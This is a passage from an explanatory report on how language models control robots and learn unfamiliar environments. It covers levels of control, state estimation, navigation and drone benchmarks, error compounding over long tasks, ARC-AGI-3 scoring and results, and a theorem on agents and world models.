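Average success fell at every step from S1 to S4, but only the step from S2 to S3 removes the high-level functions. The step from S1 to S2 removes exact knowledge of the scene, and the step from S3 to S4 removes documentation, so the total fall reflects more than the change in abstraction. The drop from S2 to S3 may understate the effect of losing the high-level functions, because the models also gain usage examples at that step.

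Programs also crashed more often at the lower levels, but Fu and colleagues conclude that this explains only part of the fall. The rest came from programs that ran but did the wrong thing. *LMs Can Zero-Shot on Robotics Tasks*, the project's web page, reports that weaker and open models had the most trouble producing code that ran. These models also gained the most from high-level functions.

At S4, the best models averaged just over 30%, compared with 88.5% for programs written by people. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while the people could run their programs, read the errors and try again. Seven of the paper's authors, each with at least two years of experience in programming robots, wrote the human programs using the same functions as the models. The simple cube tasks took them a few hours, but inserting the peg and handing an object from arm to arm took two to three weeks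 each. The 88.5% is therefore a good estimate of what the functions make possible, but not of what an expert would achieve in one attempt without feedback.

Feedback also made a large difference. In a second set of levels, the models could run a program, read its output and write another without resetting the scene. Error messages and printed values helped most models. Adding raw camera images made them worse, but adding a written description of what had changed in the scene made them better. With these descriptions and several turns, Gemini 3 Pro did better using low-level functions than it had with high-level functions and a single attempt. Its first drafts often contained errors that it could find and fix, so its S3 and S4 scores understate its knowledge of robot programming. The researchers then built a fuller system, CaP-Agent0, around this result.

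High-level functions also have a drawback, because a program can do only what the functions' designers provided for. One spill-wiping program the model wrote first used a vision model to point to the "brown spill". If that failed, the program searched for a "stain" and then for "brown liquid". In another program, the model discarded the grasp planner's highest-rated suggestions because they came from the side, and chose one from above as safer on a table. With only a single function for picking things up, the model could not have made either decision.

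### Programming a robot dog

Writing software for a robot is one of the things current models do best, provided the robot can already walk. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 experiment in which eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, tried to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. One team of four could use Claude, and the other had only the internet. After practicing with the manufacturer's handheld controller, each team had to connect a computer to the dog's camera and *lidar* (a laser sensor that measures distances) and write a program to drive the dog. The teams then had to track the dog's position, detect the ball, and make the dog fetch it by itself.

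The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the hardware, where the other team dismissed the easiest method after reading bad advice online and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. Neither team got the dog to fetch the ball autonomously. With only two teams and one day, the experiment gives little evidence of how much Claude helps in general. The team used Claude Opus 4.1, which could not do the tasks alone and got stuck at connecting to the dog.

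Ten months later, Claude hardly needed the team. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 and limited the human's part to plugging in a laptop, entering the first prompt, and approving commands and the move to each new task. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the totals were:

| Who did the work | Time | 
|---|---|
| Team without Claude, 2025 | 361 minutes |
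| Team with Claude Opus 4.1, 2025 | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 (average of three trials) | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Opus 4.7 also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude had. It chose an outdated method for detecting the ball but made it work.

Opus 4.7 still could not get the dog to fetch the ball. Its program walked the dog behind the ball, lined it up and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control to bring it back. People steering the dog by hand had managed this after some practice, by watching where each nudge sent the ball and adjusting the next one. The human programmers of 2025 had also failed to make the dog fetch autonomously, though a researcher with more robotics experience later succeeded. Ilie and colleagues think it very likely that current Claude models could too, with more time and supporting software.

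The manufacturer's software handled the dog's walking in every task, so low-level control of the legs was not the obstacle. Opus 4.7 had high-level commands for moving the dog but none for moving the ball, and it had to work out for itself how the dog's movements would move the ball. The level of control therefore matters less than whether the available commands cover the hard part of the task. A "walk forward" command covers nearly all of the work of reaching a table, but little of the work of rolling a light ball across a floor.

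### Whose knowledge the score measures

An interface gap can arise because one interface supplies knowledge the model lacks, or because it lets the model use knowledge it already has. GPT-5.4 could balance the quadruped by writing a program but not by setting the motors itself. Writing a program gave it no new information about balance. Python and clean sensor readings helped, but most of the credit belongs to the model, which wrote the rule that the computer carried out. Its failure under direct control shows that it had knowledge it could not apply one command at a time.

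A function that picks up a cube contains its designers' decisions about how to find an object, which side to approach it from, how far above it to pause and when to close the gripper. When a model succeeds using such a function, the designers share the credit. In the earlier formula S = k · u · e, the function raises k without teaching the model anything, because the model now needs to know less, and it raises e because the designers have already tested the movement. A model that scores well at S1 and badly at S4 may know what to do with the cubes but little about camera coordinates, and its S1 score alone would not show this gap.

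Even with high-level functions, success still depends partly on the model. Fu and colleagues looked at programs that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, wrote for putting a red cube on a green one. In one of them, the robot moves to the green cube and opens its gripper without having picked up the red cube, because the program never calls the available grasping functions. The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning, and its success at stacking rose from 4% to 44% in simulation and from 12% to 76% on a real arm. The functions stayed the same, so the improvement came from the model.

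Researchers disagree about which level of control makes the better test. Fu and colleagues want to judge robot-programming agents mainly on low-level functions, since success there cannot come from an elaborate set of functions built for the task. Berman and colleagues warn that testing a model in isolation understates what it can do in practice, because anyone deploying a robot would give the model a competent controller. Low-level functions suit a test of what a model has learned, but a test of what a robot might do with that model in charge should supply the best functions available. Using a score from either test to answer the other question is misleading.

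Changing the level of control does not affect every system by the same amount, or always in the same direction. *Physical AI* describes a comparison in which one type of learned policy did better when it output positions rather than speeds, while two other types did better with speeds. An interface gap is specific to one model and one pair of interfaces, so a gap measured on one model is only a rough guide to the gap on another.

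Every model in these studies predates GPT-6 Astra, so their figures are limited evidence about current systems. Newer tests include Astra. In *RobotWorld* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), it completed 16 of 84 tasks when it could send only direct commands, with the robots' built-in controllers still running underneath. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let the models choose their own level of control. With only the robots' sensors to go by, they mostly sent commands directly if the simulator paused for them, but wrote programs in 97% of the attempts sampled if it kept running. Under these same conditions, only models that had trained a policy won a soccer match between humanoids. Astra won 10–8 with a policy it had trained and lost 3–13 with a walking program it had written by hand. In the version of the match it won, it also had a graphics processor, a training library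 and a worked example, so the level of control was not the only difference.

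## Losing track of the scene and of the robot's position

Whatever level of control a model has, it must choose commands that suit the robot's situation, and a camera image shows only part of that situation. A model can correctly name the door, the water cooler and the table in a picture without knowing which corridor the robot is in, which way it faces or whether it finished its last turn. Engineers call working this out *state estimation*. The *state* is the set of facts needed to predict what the next command will do. For a robot walking on a flat floor, it includes at least two numbers for position and one for heading. For an arm, it also includes where the objects are and whether the gripper is holding one.

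### Predicting the state and correcting it

Robot software usually tracks the state in two steps. It predicts the new state from the old one and the latest command. Then it takes a measurement and moves the prediction part of the way towards it:

new estimate = prediction + K · (measurement − prediction).

K lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how reliable the prediction and the measurement are. If the prediction is typically wrong by p and the measurement by m, and the two errors are unrelated, the best K is p² / (p² + m²).

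Suppose a model commands a turn of 90°, but the robot's feet slip and it turns only 70°. The predicted turn is 90°, with a typical error of 10°. The camera image gives 70°, with a typical error of 20°. K, the weight given to the measurement, is then 0.2, and the new estimate is 86°, still 16° too high. Using a compass with a typical error of 1° instead makes K about 0.99 and brings the estimate down to 70.2°.

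The further a robot walks with an error in its heading, the further it ends up from its intended path. If the heading is wrong by an angle δ, then after a distance d the robot is d · sin δ to one side of that path. An error of 16° over 7.6 m puts it 2.1 m off.

A language model connected to a robot usually has no estimator of this kind. At every turn, it must work out the robot's situation from a record of its earlier commands, images and comments. A model that assumes its last command worked is in effect using K = 0.

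### Eleven navigation tasks

Models were already known to be weak at this in 2025. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as a robot's high-level planner, without the VLA that would normally handle fine movement. The best models scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. They had the most trouble with social understanding and multi-step spatial planning. Models with extra training in reasoning about physical settings did no better.

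The navigation tests by Berman and colleagues give a more detailed picture of models from the first half of 2026. The model sent walking and turning speeds to the simulated quadruped and from time to time received an image from a forward-facing camera. The eleven tasks were:

| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Find the X | Walk to a table 25 feet (7.6 m) away marked with a blue X, starting from a random heading |
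| Visual search | Find a red sphere hidden behind obstacles in a walled arena |
| Colour sequence | Visit coloured circles in a given order |
| Return home | Follow markers along a winding path, then walk back after the markers vanish |
| Maze | Get through a newly generated maze without a map |
| Invisible walls | Reach a visible goal when unseen walls block the direct path |
| Obstacle course | Pass through gaps of varying width, which requires knowing the robot's own size |
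| One-shot course | Plan every command from a map, with no camera |
| Drift detection | Patrol four points while the software secretly adds a growing error to the commands |
| Turn correction | Notice from the next image that a turn was incomplete, and finish it |
| Exploration report | Roam an arena, then answer questions about its layout from memory |

Most of these tasks are hard because the model has to relate each picture to the next, and both to the commands it sent in between. Recognising what is in the picture, such as a blue X, is usually easy.

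Claude Opus 4.6's combined score of about 40 out of 100 hardly changed with the amount of reasoning. Claude Mythos Preview's score ranged from 40.2 to 54.1, and it was the only model to gain much from a larger reasoning budget. Part of that range may come from the lowest adaptive setting, at which almost every model did badly. Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6 on turn correction, so it was better at detecting that a command had fallen short. But it scored 3% on the invisible walls, compared with 15% for Opus 4.6. Each model had 100 trials per condition across the whole suite, or about nine per task if they were evenly divided, so a gap on a single task may be partly chance.

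The researchers then added perceptual aids. The compass helped every configuration, and it gives the robot's heading, which a model can lose track of when the robot slips during a turn, as in the example above. A crosshair on the image made little difference, and a depth heatmap laid over the image slightly worsened the stronger models' performance.

A third aid replaced the forward view with one from a camera behind and above the robot. This lowered Opus 4.6's score by 3.6 points but raised Opus 4.7's by 5.8 and Mythos Preview's by 10.7. The new view helped on tasks that required the model to track its own position, such as the colour sequence, but hurt most models on turn correction, where they needed to see what lay ahead. Stronger models seem better able to use an outside view of the robot, while the weaker ones gained more from being given a number.

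On a real quadruped, many models stopped the robot more than a metre short of the table with the X. Some older models walked it past the table and reported that it was getting closer while the distance grew. Grok 4.1 Fast recognised the table in a glass door's reflection but mistook the reflection for the table's actual position, and the researchers had to stop the robot as it headed for the door. No model completed a loop of the office corridors by sight alone with any harness the researchers tried. Sometimes a model concluded that the robot was well along a corridor it had not yet turned into, then ordered another turn or sent the robot in the wrong direction.

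By November 2026, leading models could reliably walk a humanoid robot to a goal in simulation. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports that every model tested walked a humanoid to the goal, without moving a package, in every navigation episode. Each model first had five practice episodes and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. Walking to one goal requires less memory than returning home without markers, so the result does not show how current models would do on the harder tasks in the table.

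### Distances for the arm

An arm bolted to a table cannot get lost, but its model still has to locate objects. A camera image gives an object's direction and not its distance. In the standard pinhole model of a camera, an object that appears x pixels to the right of the image's centre is

X = x · Z / f

to the right of the camera's axis, where Z is its distance along that axis and f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 500, x = 100 and a true distance of 40 cm, the object is 8 cm to the right. A model that guesses the distance at 50 cm will aim 2 cm too far to the right and 10 cm too deep. It can recognise the plate perfectly and close the gripper on air.

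This may be why the movable cursor, which gives the distance at a chosen point, helped so much in the kitchen tests. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 50 attempts (6%) without the cursor and 16 of 50 (32%) with it, a difference too large to put down to chance. The other models also gained a lot. A depth map contains a distance for every point in view, but the model has to find the right point, read its shade and convert that into centimetres. Berman and colleagues suggest that the signal in the depth maps and object outlines was too diffuse to help reliably. The cursor and the compass, which helped every model, each gave one relevant fact in text.

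### Pictures or descriptions

Since text works so well, the same researchers tested whether models would do better without images. They replaced the camera images with descriptions written by Gemini 3.1, the best of their models at answering questions about images. Older Claude models improved. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did slightly worse, and Gemini's performance dropped more than theirs.

The older models may have gained from the change in format, from Gemini's better visual perception, or from both. Gemini's own loss is easier to interpret. If the model that did worse was the same Gemini 3.1 that wrote the descriptions, its perception did not change, and the loss came from details the descriptions left out. Newer models were evidently using spatial information in the images that the descriptions did not preserve.

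The robot-programming tests by Fu and colleagues seem to conflict with this. Models did worse when given raw images between attempts, but better when given descriptions of the images written by a second model. The researchers hypothesize a "cross-modal alignment gap": training rarely requires a model to reason about program code and pictures of a physical task together, so it struggles to use the pictures while writing code.

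The experiment does not isolate that cause, because the second model did more than turn pictures into words. It also compared each image with the previous one and stated whether the task was complete. The coding model received neither the comparison nor the verdict in the image condition. In one later case, the describer also did part of the planning. The robot had to put a blue cube on a yellow one, but the blue cube was at the bottom of a tower of three. The describer pointed out the obstruction and listed the moves needed to rearrange the tower.

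Three further conditions would separate the explanations. In one, the describer would report only what is in the current image. In another, the coding model would see the old and new images side by side and be told to compare them. In a third, it would get only the verdict on whether the task was finished. If plain descriptions gave most of the benefit, that would strongly support the alignment hypothesis. If the verdict gave most of it, that would mean the models mainly had trouble knowing when to stop or try again. The kitchen arm results fit either explanation, because those models sent movements instead of writing code, and the newest came out later than the models Fu and colleagues tested.

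### How one bad map spreads

Errors about the scene are especially harmful when later calculations depend on them. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* describes Drone-Bench, a 2026 benchmark in which a model writes the software for a small indoor drone that must find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real and simulated settings, divided the mission into five sub-tasks:

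1. *Reconstruct*: turn videos of the office into a 3D model and slice it into a flat map of obstacles.
2. *Localize*: match the drone's current view to earlier video frames whose camera positions are known, and so place the drone on the map.
3. *Navigate*: plan a route between rooms and fly it, calling Localize throughout to correct for inaccurate controls.
4. *Detect*: find the person in the video feed from a reference photo of their face.
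5. *Follow*: keep the person in the centre of the picture and at a steady distance.

Andon Labs' staff, who are AI specialists but not full-time roboticists, worked with coding agents to write a baseline algorithm for each of the five sub-tasks. They showed that the algorithms together could complete the mission. A model passes a sub-task if it does at least as well as the baseline in a software simulation. The baseline reflects what people can achieve with AI help and a realistic amount of effort, and better solutions exist.

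Of the 15 models tested, from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 did best. In its best runs it passed every sub-task except Reconstruct, where the top result was about 47% of the baseline. Across all the models, the easiest sub-tasks were Detect and Follow, which depend mainly on the current image, and the hardest were Reconstruct and Localize, which require fitting many images into one consistent geometry.

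Fable 5 then flew a real drone. It followed the person more closely than the baseline did, but it could not get from room to room, and on one flight it mistook a wall for a doorway. If the reconstruction puts a doorway 60 cm to the left of its true position, Navigate plans a route through the doorway on the map, which leads into the wall. When the drone drifts off that route, even toward the real doorway, Localize works as designed and steers it back toward the wall.

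The formula for K assumes that the errors in the prediction and the measurement are unrelated. Here both depend on the same faulty map, so more measurements don't reveal the fault. A model can pass Localize and Navigate in simulation and still have this problem, because a sub-task tested separately doesn't have to start from the model's own reconstruction.

In one submission, Fable 5 worked out the tilt of the drone's camera to within four degrees by extending the grout lines on the floor to their vanishing point, so its problem was not ignorance of geometry. The test used just one office, with slow flight and few people, and newer models may reconstruct rooms better. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, models draw floor plans of 50 apartments from about 20 photographs each. Gemini 4 Carbon, which was not among the 15 models in the drone tests, matches the human score of 0.586, on a scale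 where random plans get 0 and perfect ones 1. The score mainly reflects whether the plan connects the right rooms. A plan can do that with a doorway half a metre out of place, which is accurate enough for describing an apartment but not for flying through it.

### Twenty steps in a row

Long tasks accumulate errors even when no step passes a fault on to the next. If a task has twenty steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all twenty succeed together with a probability of

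0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Now suppose the model notices every failure, undoes it and retries the step once. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, and the whole task, which usually fails without retries, succeeds with probability 0.9975²⁰ ≈ 0.95.

If the model notices only a share d of its failures, each step succeeds with a probability of 0.95 + 0.05 × d × 0.95:

| Share of failures noticed | Chance of completing all twenty steps |
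|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Half | 59% |
| 80% | 79% |
| 90% | 86% |
| All | 95% |

False alarms can cancel the gain. Suppose the model detects every failure but also classifies 5% of its successes as failures, and that repeating a step that worked ruins the task. Each step then succeeds with a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.95, and the chance of completing the whole task falls back to 36%.

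*I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions* (Gorpynich, 2026) describes a hobby project in which Claude flies a small drone by sending it short text commands over Wi-Fi. If the drone's "ok" reply goes missing, "forward 50" may or may not have worked, and sending it again could move the drone twice as far. The control software therefore never resends a movement command. The drone reports its height and heading ten times a second, but not its position in the room, so the software has to use the camera to judge whether the drone moved forward.

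The calculation also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. That is reasonable if the gripper slipped, but not if the map is wrong, because the drone will run into the same wall again. When failures share a cause like this, retries are much less useful. But for the same 95% success rate per step, all twenty steps are more likely to work the first time, because the failures are concentrated in fewer attempts at the whole task.

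Mistakes on a tabletop are often easy to undo but harder to notice, because the model usually judges the result with the same perception and assumptions that caused the error. In a plain corridor, a 70° turn looks much like a 90° turn, and a gripper that has closed just beside a plate can look as if it is holding it. A separate measurement helps more than a second look at the same picture. When Fu and colleagues gave their models no images, the successful ones wrote such measurements into their programs, for example comparing the heights of two cubes to confirm that one was on top of the other.

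The same study suggests how much recovery helps. In two simulated household tasks, a wheeled robot had to find and pick up a radio or a soda can. Programs that a model wrote in one attempt, without revising them, picked up the can in 32% of 25 trials. CaP-Agent0, the fuller system that checks the results and revises its program, succeeded in 72%, the same as a program written by people. It could choose a new grasp after knocking the can over. In the radio task, the robot often came so close that it lost sight of the radio. CaP-Agent0 detected this from its feedback and moved to get a better view. It succeeded in 56% of trials, against 24% for the single-attempt programs and 36% for the human-written one. The lead over the human-written program is 14 successes to 9, which could be chance. CaP-Agent0 also had a library of tested functions and combined several candidate programs, so its higher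 success rates can't be attributed to feedback alone.

Models have become much better at spotting errors when asked to. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026) reports on a test, tracked by the research group Epoch AI, in which a model must identify the assembly mistake in a photograph of IKEA furniture. The best model of November 2025 was right 28% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra reached about 80% in September 2026. When a model is carrying out a task itself, however, it has to decide when to check. Fu and colleagues found that models with a simple prompt and no images failed the cube-restacking task, and that they started moving the cubes without first writing code to check how they were arranged.

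## Learning the rules of an unfamiliar environment by acting in it

The models that steered the quadruped already knew that one number set its walking speed and another its turning speed. A model connected to a machine or program without a manual has to find out what each control does, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it.

Formally, the agent doesn't know the function T that gives the next state, s′ = T(s, a), after it takes action a in state s. It also doesn't know which states count as winning. Zeng, Wang and colleagues split the learning of T into two problems in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The agent must decide what the state consists of, such as which patches of colour form a single object, before it can learn how actions change that state.

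In a game with five unlabelled keys, pressing the third key might move a blue square one cell to the right. The key may move that square, every blue object, or whichever object the player touched last. Pressing it again straight away will probably not show which rule is right. A better test is to bring a second blue object into view first, because the three rules then predict different results. If every press rules out half of the remaining candidates, four presses are enough to find the right rule among sixteen. As in the bandit games, the player has to use some actions to learn, but here it must learn a whole set of rules instead of one average reward per button.

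### Games without instructions

The best-known test of this ability is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests and competitions for AI systems, released it in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the player gets no instructions, rules or stated goals. It sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last action, or click on a cell. Nothing changes until it acts. According to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, models receive the grid as text, and each action returns only the new grid and the current level.

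The ARC Prize Foundation designed the games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) to keep general knowledge from helping. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and green does not mean "go". They rely on basic ideas, for example that objects persist and collide, that one thing can be inside another, and that some objects pursue goals. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.

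Ten members of the public tried each game without having seen it before, and the foundation kept the game only if at least two of them completed every level. In total, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. The foundation's summary that humans can solve 100% of the games is true of people as a group, but a typical person might not solve them all.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation uses another 55 to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for its competition. These private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, so practising on the public games should help only a little.

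### Scoring by the number of actions

The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. For each level, let h be the human baseline, which is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed the level, and let a be the model's number of actions. Thinking is free, because only actions that affect the game count. The level score is

S = (h / a)²,

with a cap for models that need far fewer actions than people. A level that the model does not complete scores 0. The score for the game is an average of the level scores, weighted by level number. Here is an invented example with five levels:

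| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50 | not completed | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 4.03 and the weights to 15, so the game score is 4.03 / 15, or about 27%, even though the model completed four of the five levels. The benchmark score is the average over all games. To limit costs, the testers stop a model once it has used five times the human median on a level, since completing the level would then earn only about 4%.

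### From under 1% to 81%

In the official tests, every model uses the same minimal setup, which ARC Prize now calls the Standard harness. The prompt states only that the model is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that its reply will carry over to the next turn. The model has no tools and must write down anything it will need later.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | March | 0.1% |
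| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% |

The March scores, from the foundation's paper, are close to zero. In five-level games, a model that completed only the first level of one game in every 13, at human pace, would average 0.5%. By July the results were very different. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also completed five public games that no model had beaten before. Astra's 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the three later scores come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Fable 5.2 therefore holds the record under the standard harness.

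Astra's score depended heavily on how much it reasoned between actions. It scored 35.2% with no reasoning, 17.5% at the low setting, 38.6% at medium and 62.7% at the maximum. In the robot tests, by contrast, a larger reasoning budget usually changed little. The maximum setting was also the cheapest, at $26,098 compared with $48,090 at medium, probably because a model that works out the rules sooner takes fewer turns. It still cost about $475 per game, while the human testers cost about $13 per game they attempted, plus bonuses. Astra scored 99.9% under a different harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between turns, so much of its shortfall under the standard harness came from a lack of memory.

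It is less clear whether the rise since March reflects a better general ability to learn. The foundation believes that developers' models had absorbed a lot of data resembling its two earlier tests, intentionally or not. As evidence, it cites a Gemini 3 model that used those tests' colour code, in which 3 means green, although the prompt never mentioned the code. A developer could likewise train a model on thousands of invented grid games. Keeping the test games private prevents a model from memorising solutions but does not rule out such practice, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data. Astra can clearly discover the rules of a game it has never seen, but its score is weaker evidence that it could do the same with a laboratory instrument or a robot arm.

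### A correct rule inside a false model of the game

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines how two earlier models failed at the games, where they had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The team reviewed 160 replays and reasoning records, wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

Most often, a model correctly noticed what an action did but never worked out how the game as a whole worked. In the game cd82, the player has to rotate a container to the right position and then dip it in paint to reproduce a target in the top left corner. By step 4, Opus 4.7 knew that one key rotated the container, and by step 6 it had seen another key apply the paint. It never connected the two observations, and it scored zero. In cn04, Opus 4.7 worked out at step 23 that it should rotate a shape and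 then place it. But by step 60 it was trying to make whole shapes overlap and had mistaken changes in the top row for progress.

In cd82, pressing the rotation key more times would only have confirmed that it rotates the container. To learn what the rotation was for, Opus 4.7 needed a different experiment, such as dipping the container in two orientations and comparing each result with the target. In the notation above, the model knew T for a few actions but not how their effects combined or which states counted as winning.

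Both models also mistook the games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as Breakout and wasted actions testing rules that the game did not have. World knowledge was harmful in these cases because the models inferred a full set of false rules from how the games looked.

A model could even win a level without understanding it. In ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push them, but it kept clicking targets to fill them and never recovered. Since the only sign of success is the arrival of the next level, a lucky win can look like confirmation of a false rule. Comparing the predicted result of each click with the actual one would have tested the rule better.

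The two models tended to go wrong in opposite ways. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on one theory and acted on it even when it was false. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, sometimes including the right one, but did not commit to any. In ar25, a game of mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect but then kept suggesting that the game might be Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize says that GPT-5.5 failed to compress its observations into a theory, while Opus 4.7 compressed them into the wrong one. The comparison is not quite even. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard runs, so the team used separate runs that prompted it to explain itself more. A model's written explanation may also differ from what determined its next action.

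### Astra's symbolic notes

Astra's notes under the standard harness look more like algebra than commentary. In s5i5, a game in which controls rotate coloured mechanisms and change their length, one note, `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)`, lists where to click for each operation. Another, `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, is a three-step plan. In the game wa30, Astra wrote `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west`, which records the turn number, the player's position, what the player is carrying and which way the player faces.

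Together, such notes describe the state, the effect of each control and a sequence of actions, the three things Opus 4.7 failed to connect in cd82. They are also short enough to carry from turn to turn and precise enough to test. For example, if a click at (59,11) does not lengthen the mechanism with colour 14, the rule is wrong or incomplete.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a setup called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra wrote a program to find its way, then added programs for combat and for moving patrols. Another script compared its predictions with what happened in the game. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent, based on an open model, that works similarly. It tests hypotheses in short batches of actions, then records the rules it has confirmed and the hypotheses it has ruled out. The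 agent scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. This score cannot be compared with the standard-harness scores, because the agent had tools and its designer built it for these games.

Opus 5 used symbolic notes before Astra did. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, it translated games into algebraic notation in July and worked out equations for reflections. The replays cannot show whether such notation causes success or only accompanies it. One test would be to give Astra's notes to an older model partway through a game. If the older model then completed the level, its main difficulty had been finding the rules, but if it still failed, it had also had trouble using them.

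### Practice with robots

Trial and error also mattered in the robot study by Berman and colleagues, where the models knew their controls but not exactly how the robots would respond. On the pendulum and TwinFlipper, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did very slightly better on their first attempts than most later models, but Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 improved much more from one attempt to the next. Mythos Preview was an exception, because many of its first attempts at the pendulum were already fairly good.

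The one-shot walking course shows a limit to this kind of learning. On the L-shaped hallway, Mythos Preview did well after one practice run, the Opus models did well after several, and even the smaller models eventually did too. Practice did not help on the longer course, so Berman and colleagues conclude that the models learn a particular sequence of commands and are not yet general planners.

The length of the course may also partly explain the result. Without a camera, errors in heading accumulate, so a longer route requires more exact commands. A model that had learned the robot's turning rate only roughly could pass the short course and fail the long one. A cleaner test would have the model practise in one hallway and then try a different one of the same length. The model should keep most of its improvement if it had learned how the robot moves, but lose it if it had learned a sequence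 of commands.

The same researchers tested how much the models relied on earlier turns. While a model was controlling the kitchen arm, they deleted most of its history, keeping the first 10 turns and either the latest 12 or the latest 6. With 200 attempts per condition, only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse, and some models improved. The researchers infer that the models adapt mainly to the last few steps. They suspect that during each attempt Opus 4.6 was relearning techniques that Mythos Preview already had at the start, and that older history confused the weaker models.

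However, the arm tasks don't require much memory, because the latest image shows most of what the model needs for its next movement. The result therefore doesn't show whether the models would use a longer history if they needed it. The same deletion would probably do more damage in a game whose fifth level depends on a rule from the first. One way around this is to keep notes, as the models did from their practice with the simulated humanoid. Once a model has written a rule down, it no longer needs the turns in which it discovered the rule.

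### Competence and world models

An agent that does well in an environment might have a model of how the environment works, or it might only have good habits. Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that, under certain conditions, habits without a model are not enough. The theorem has two sets of premises:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. It has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of what each action will do stay fixed over time.
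- The agent accepts any goal that consists of up to n steps in order, including goals that offer a choice between two such sequences. For every one of these goals, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. If the premises hold and n is greater than 1, an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

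|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets. Suppose the agent is a robot whose turn command works 70% of the time. The agent must press A or B and then try the turn ten times. It succeeds if it pressed A and at most k turns work, or if it pressed B and more than k work. The agent cannot influence how many turns work, so its first press reveals which result it treats as more likely. The observer repeats the bet with increasing k. The chance that at most six turns work is 35%, and the chance that at most seven work is 62%, so a perfect agent switches from B to A at k = 7, and the observer estimates the turn's success rate as 7/10.

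Longer goals allow more attempts, which makes the estimate more precise. Each attempt takes two steps, one to turn and one to go back, so ten attempts plus the first press give n = 21. With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.15 for n = 21 and at most 0.05 for n = 201. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent that has to be good only at single-step goals does not need to contain such a model.

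A high score on ARC-AGI-3 does not satisfy these premises. Each level has a single goal, whereas the theorem requires competence at every goal up to a given length. Opus 4.7 could therefore win the first level of ka59 with a false belief about clicking. The theorem also describes an agent that is already competent and does not explain how it became competent.

The theorem does not imply the converse, that an agent with an accurate world model is competent. A program could predict the result of every action perfectly and then press a key at random. The rules of chess are a perfect model of what each move does to the board, yet a beginner who has learned them still loses to a master. With unlimited computation and a known goal, an agent could work out the best action from a perfect model, but real agents have limited time and may have the goal wrong. They may also fail to use what they have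 worked out, as when Gemma calculated which button was best and pressed another. So a model that predicts well, whether in words or through a probe, may still be bad at control.

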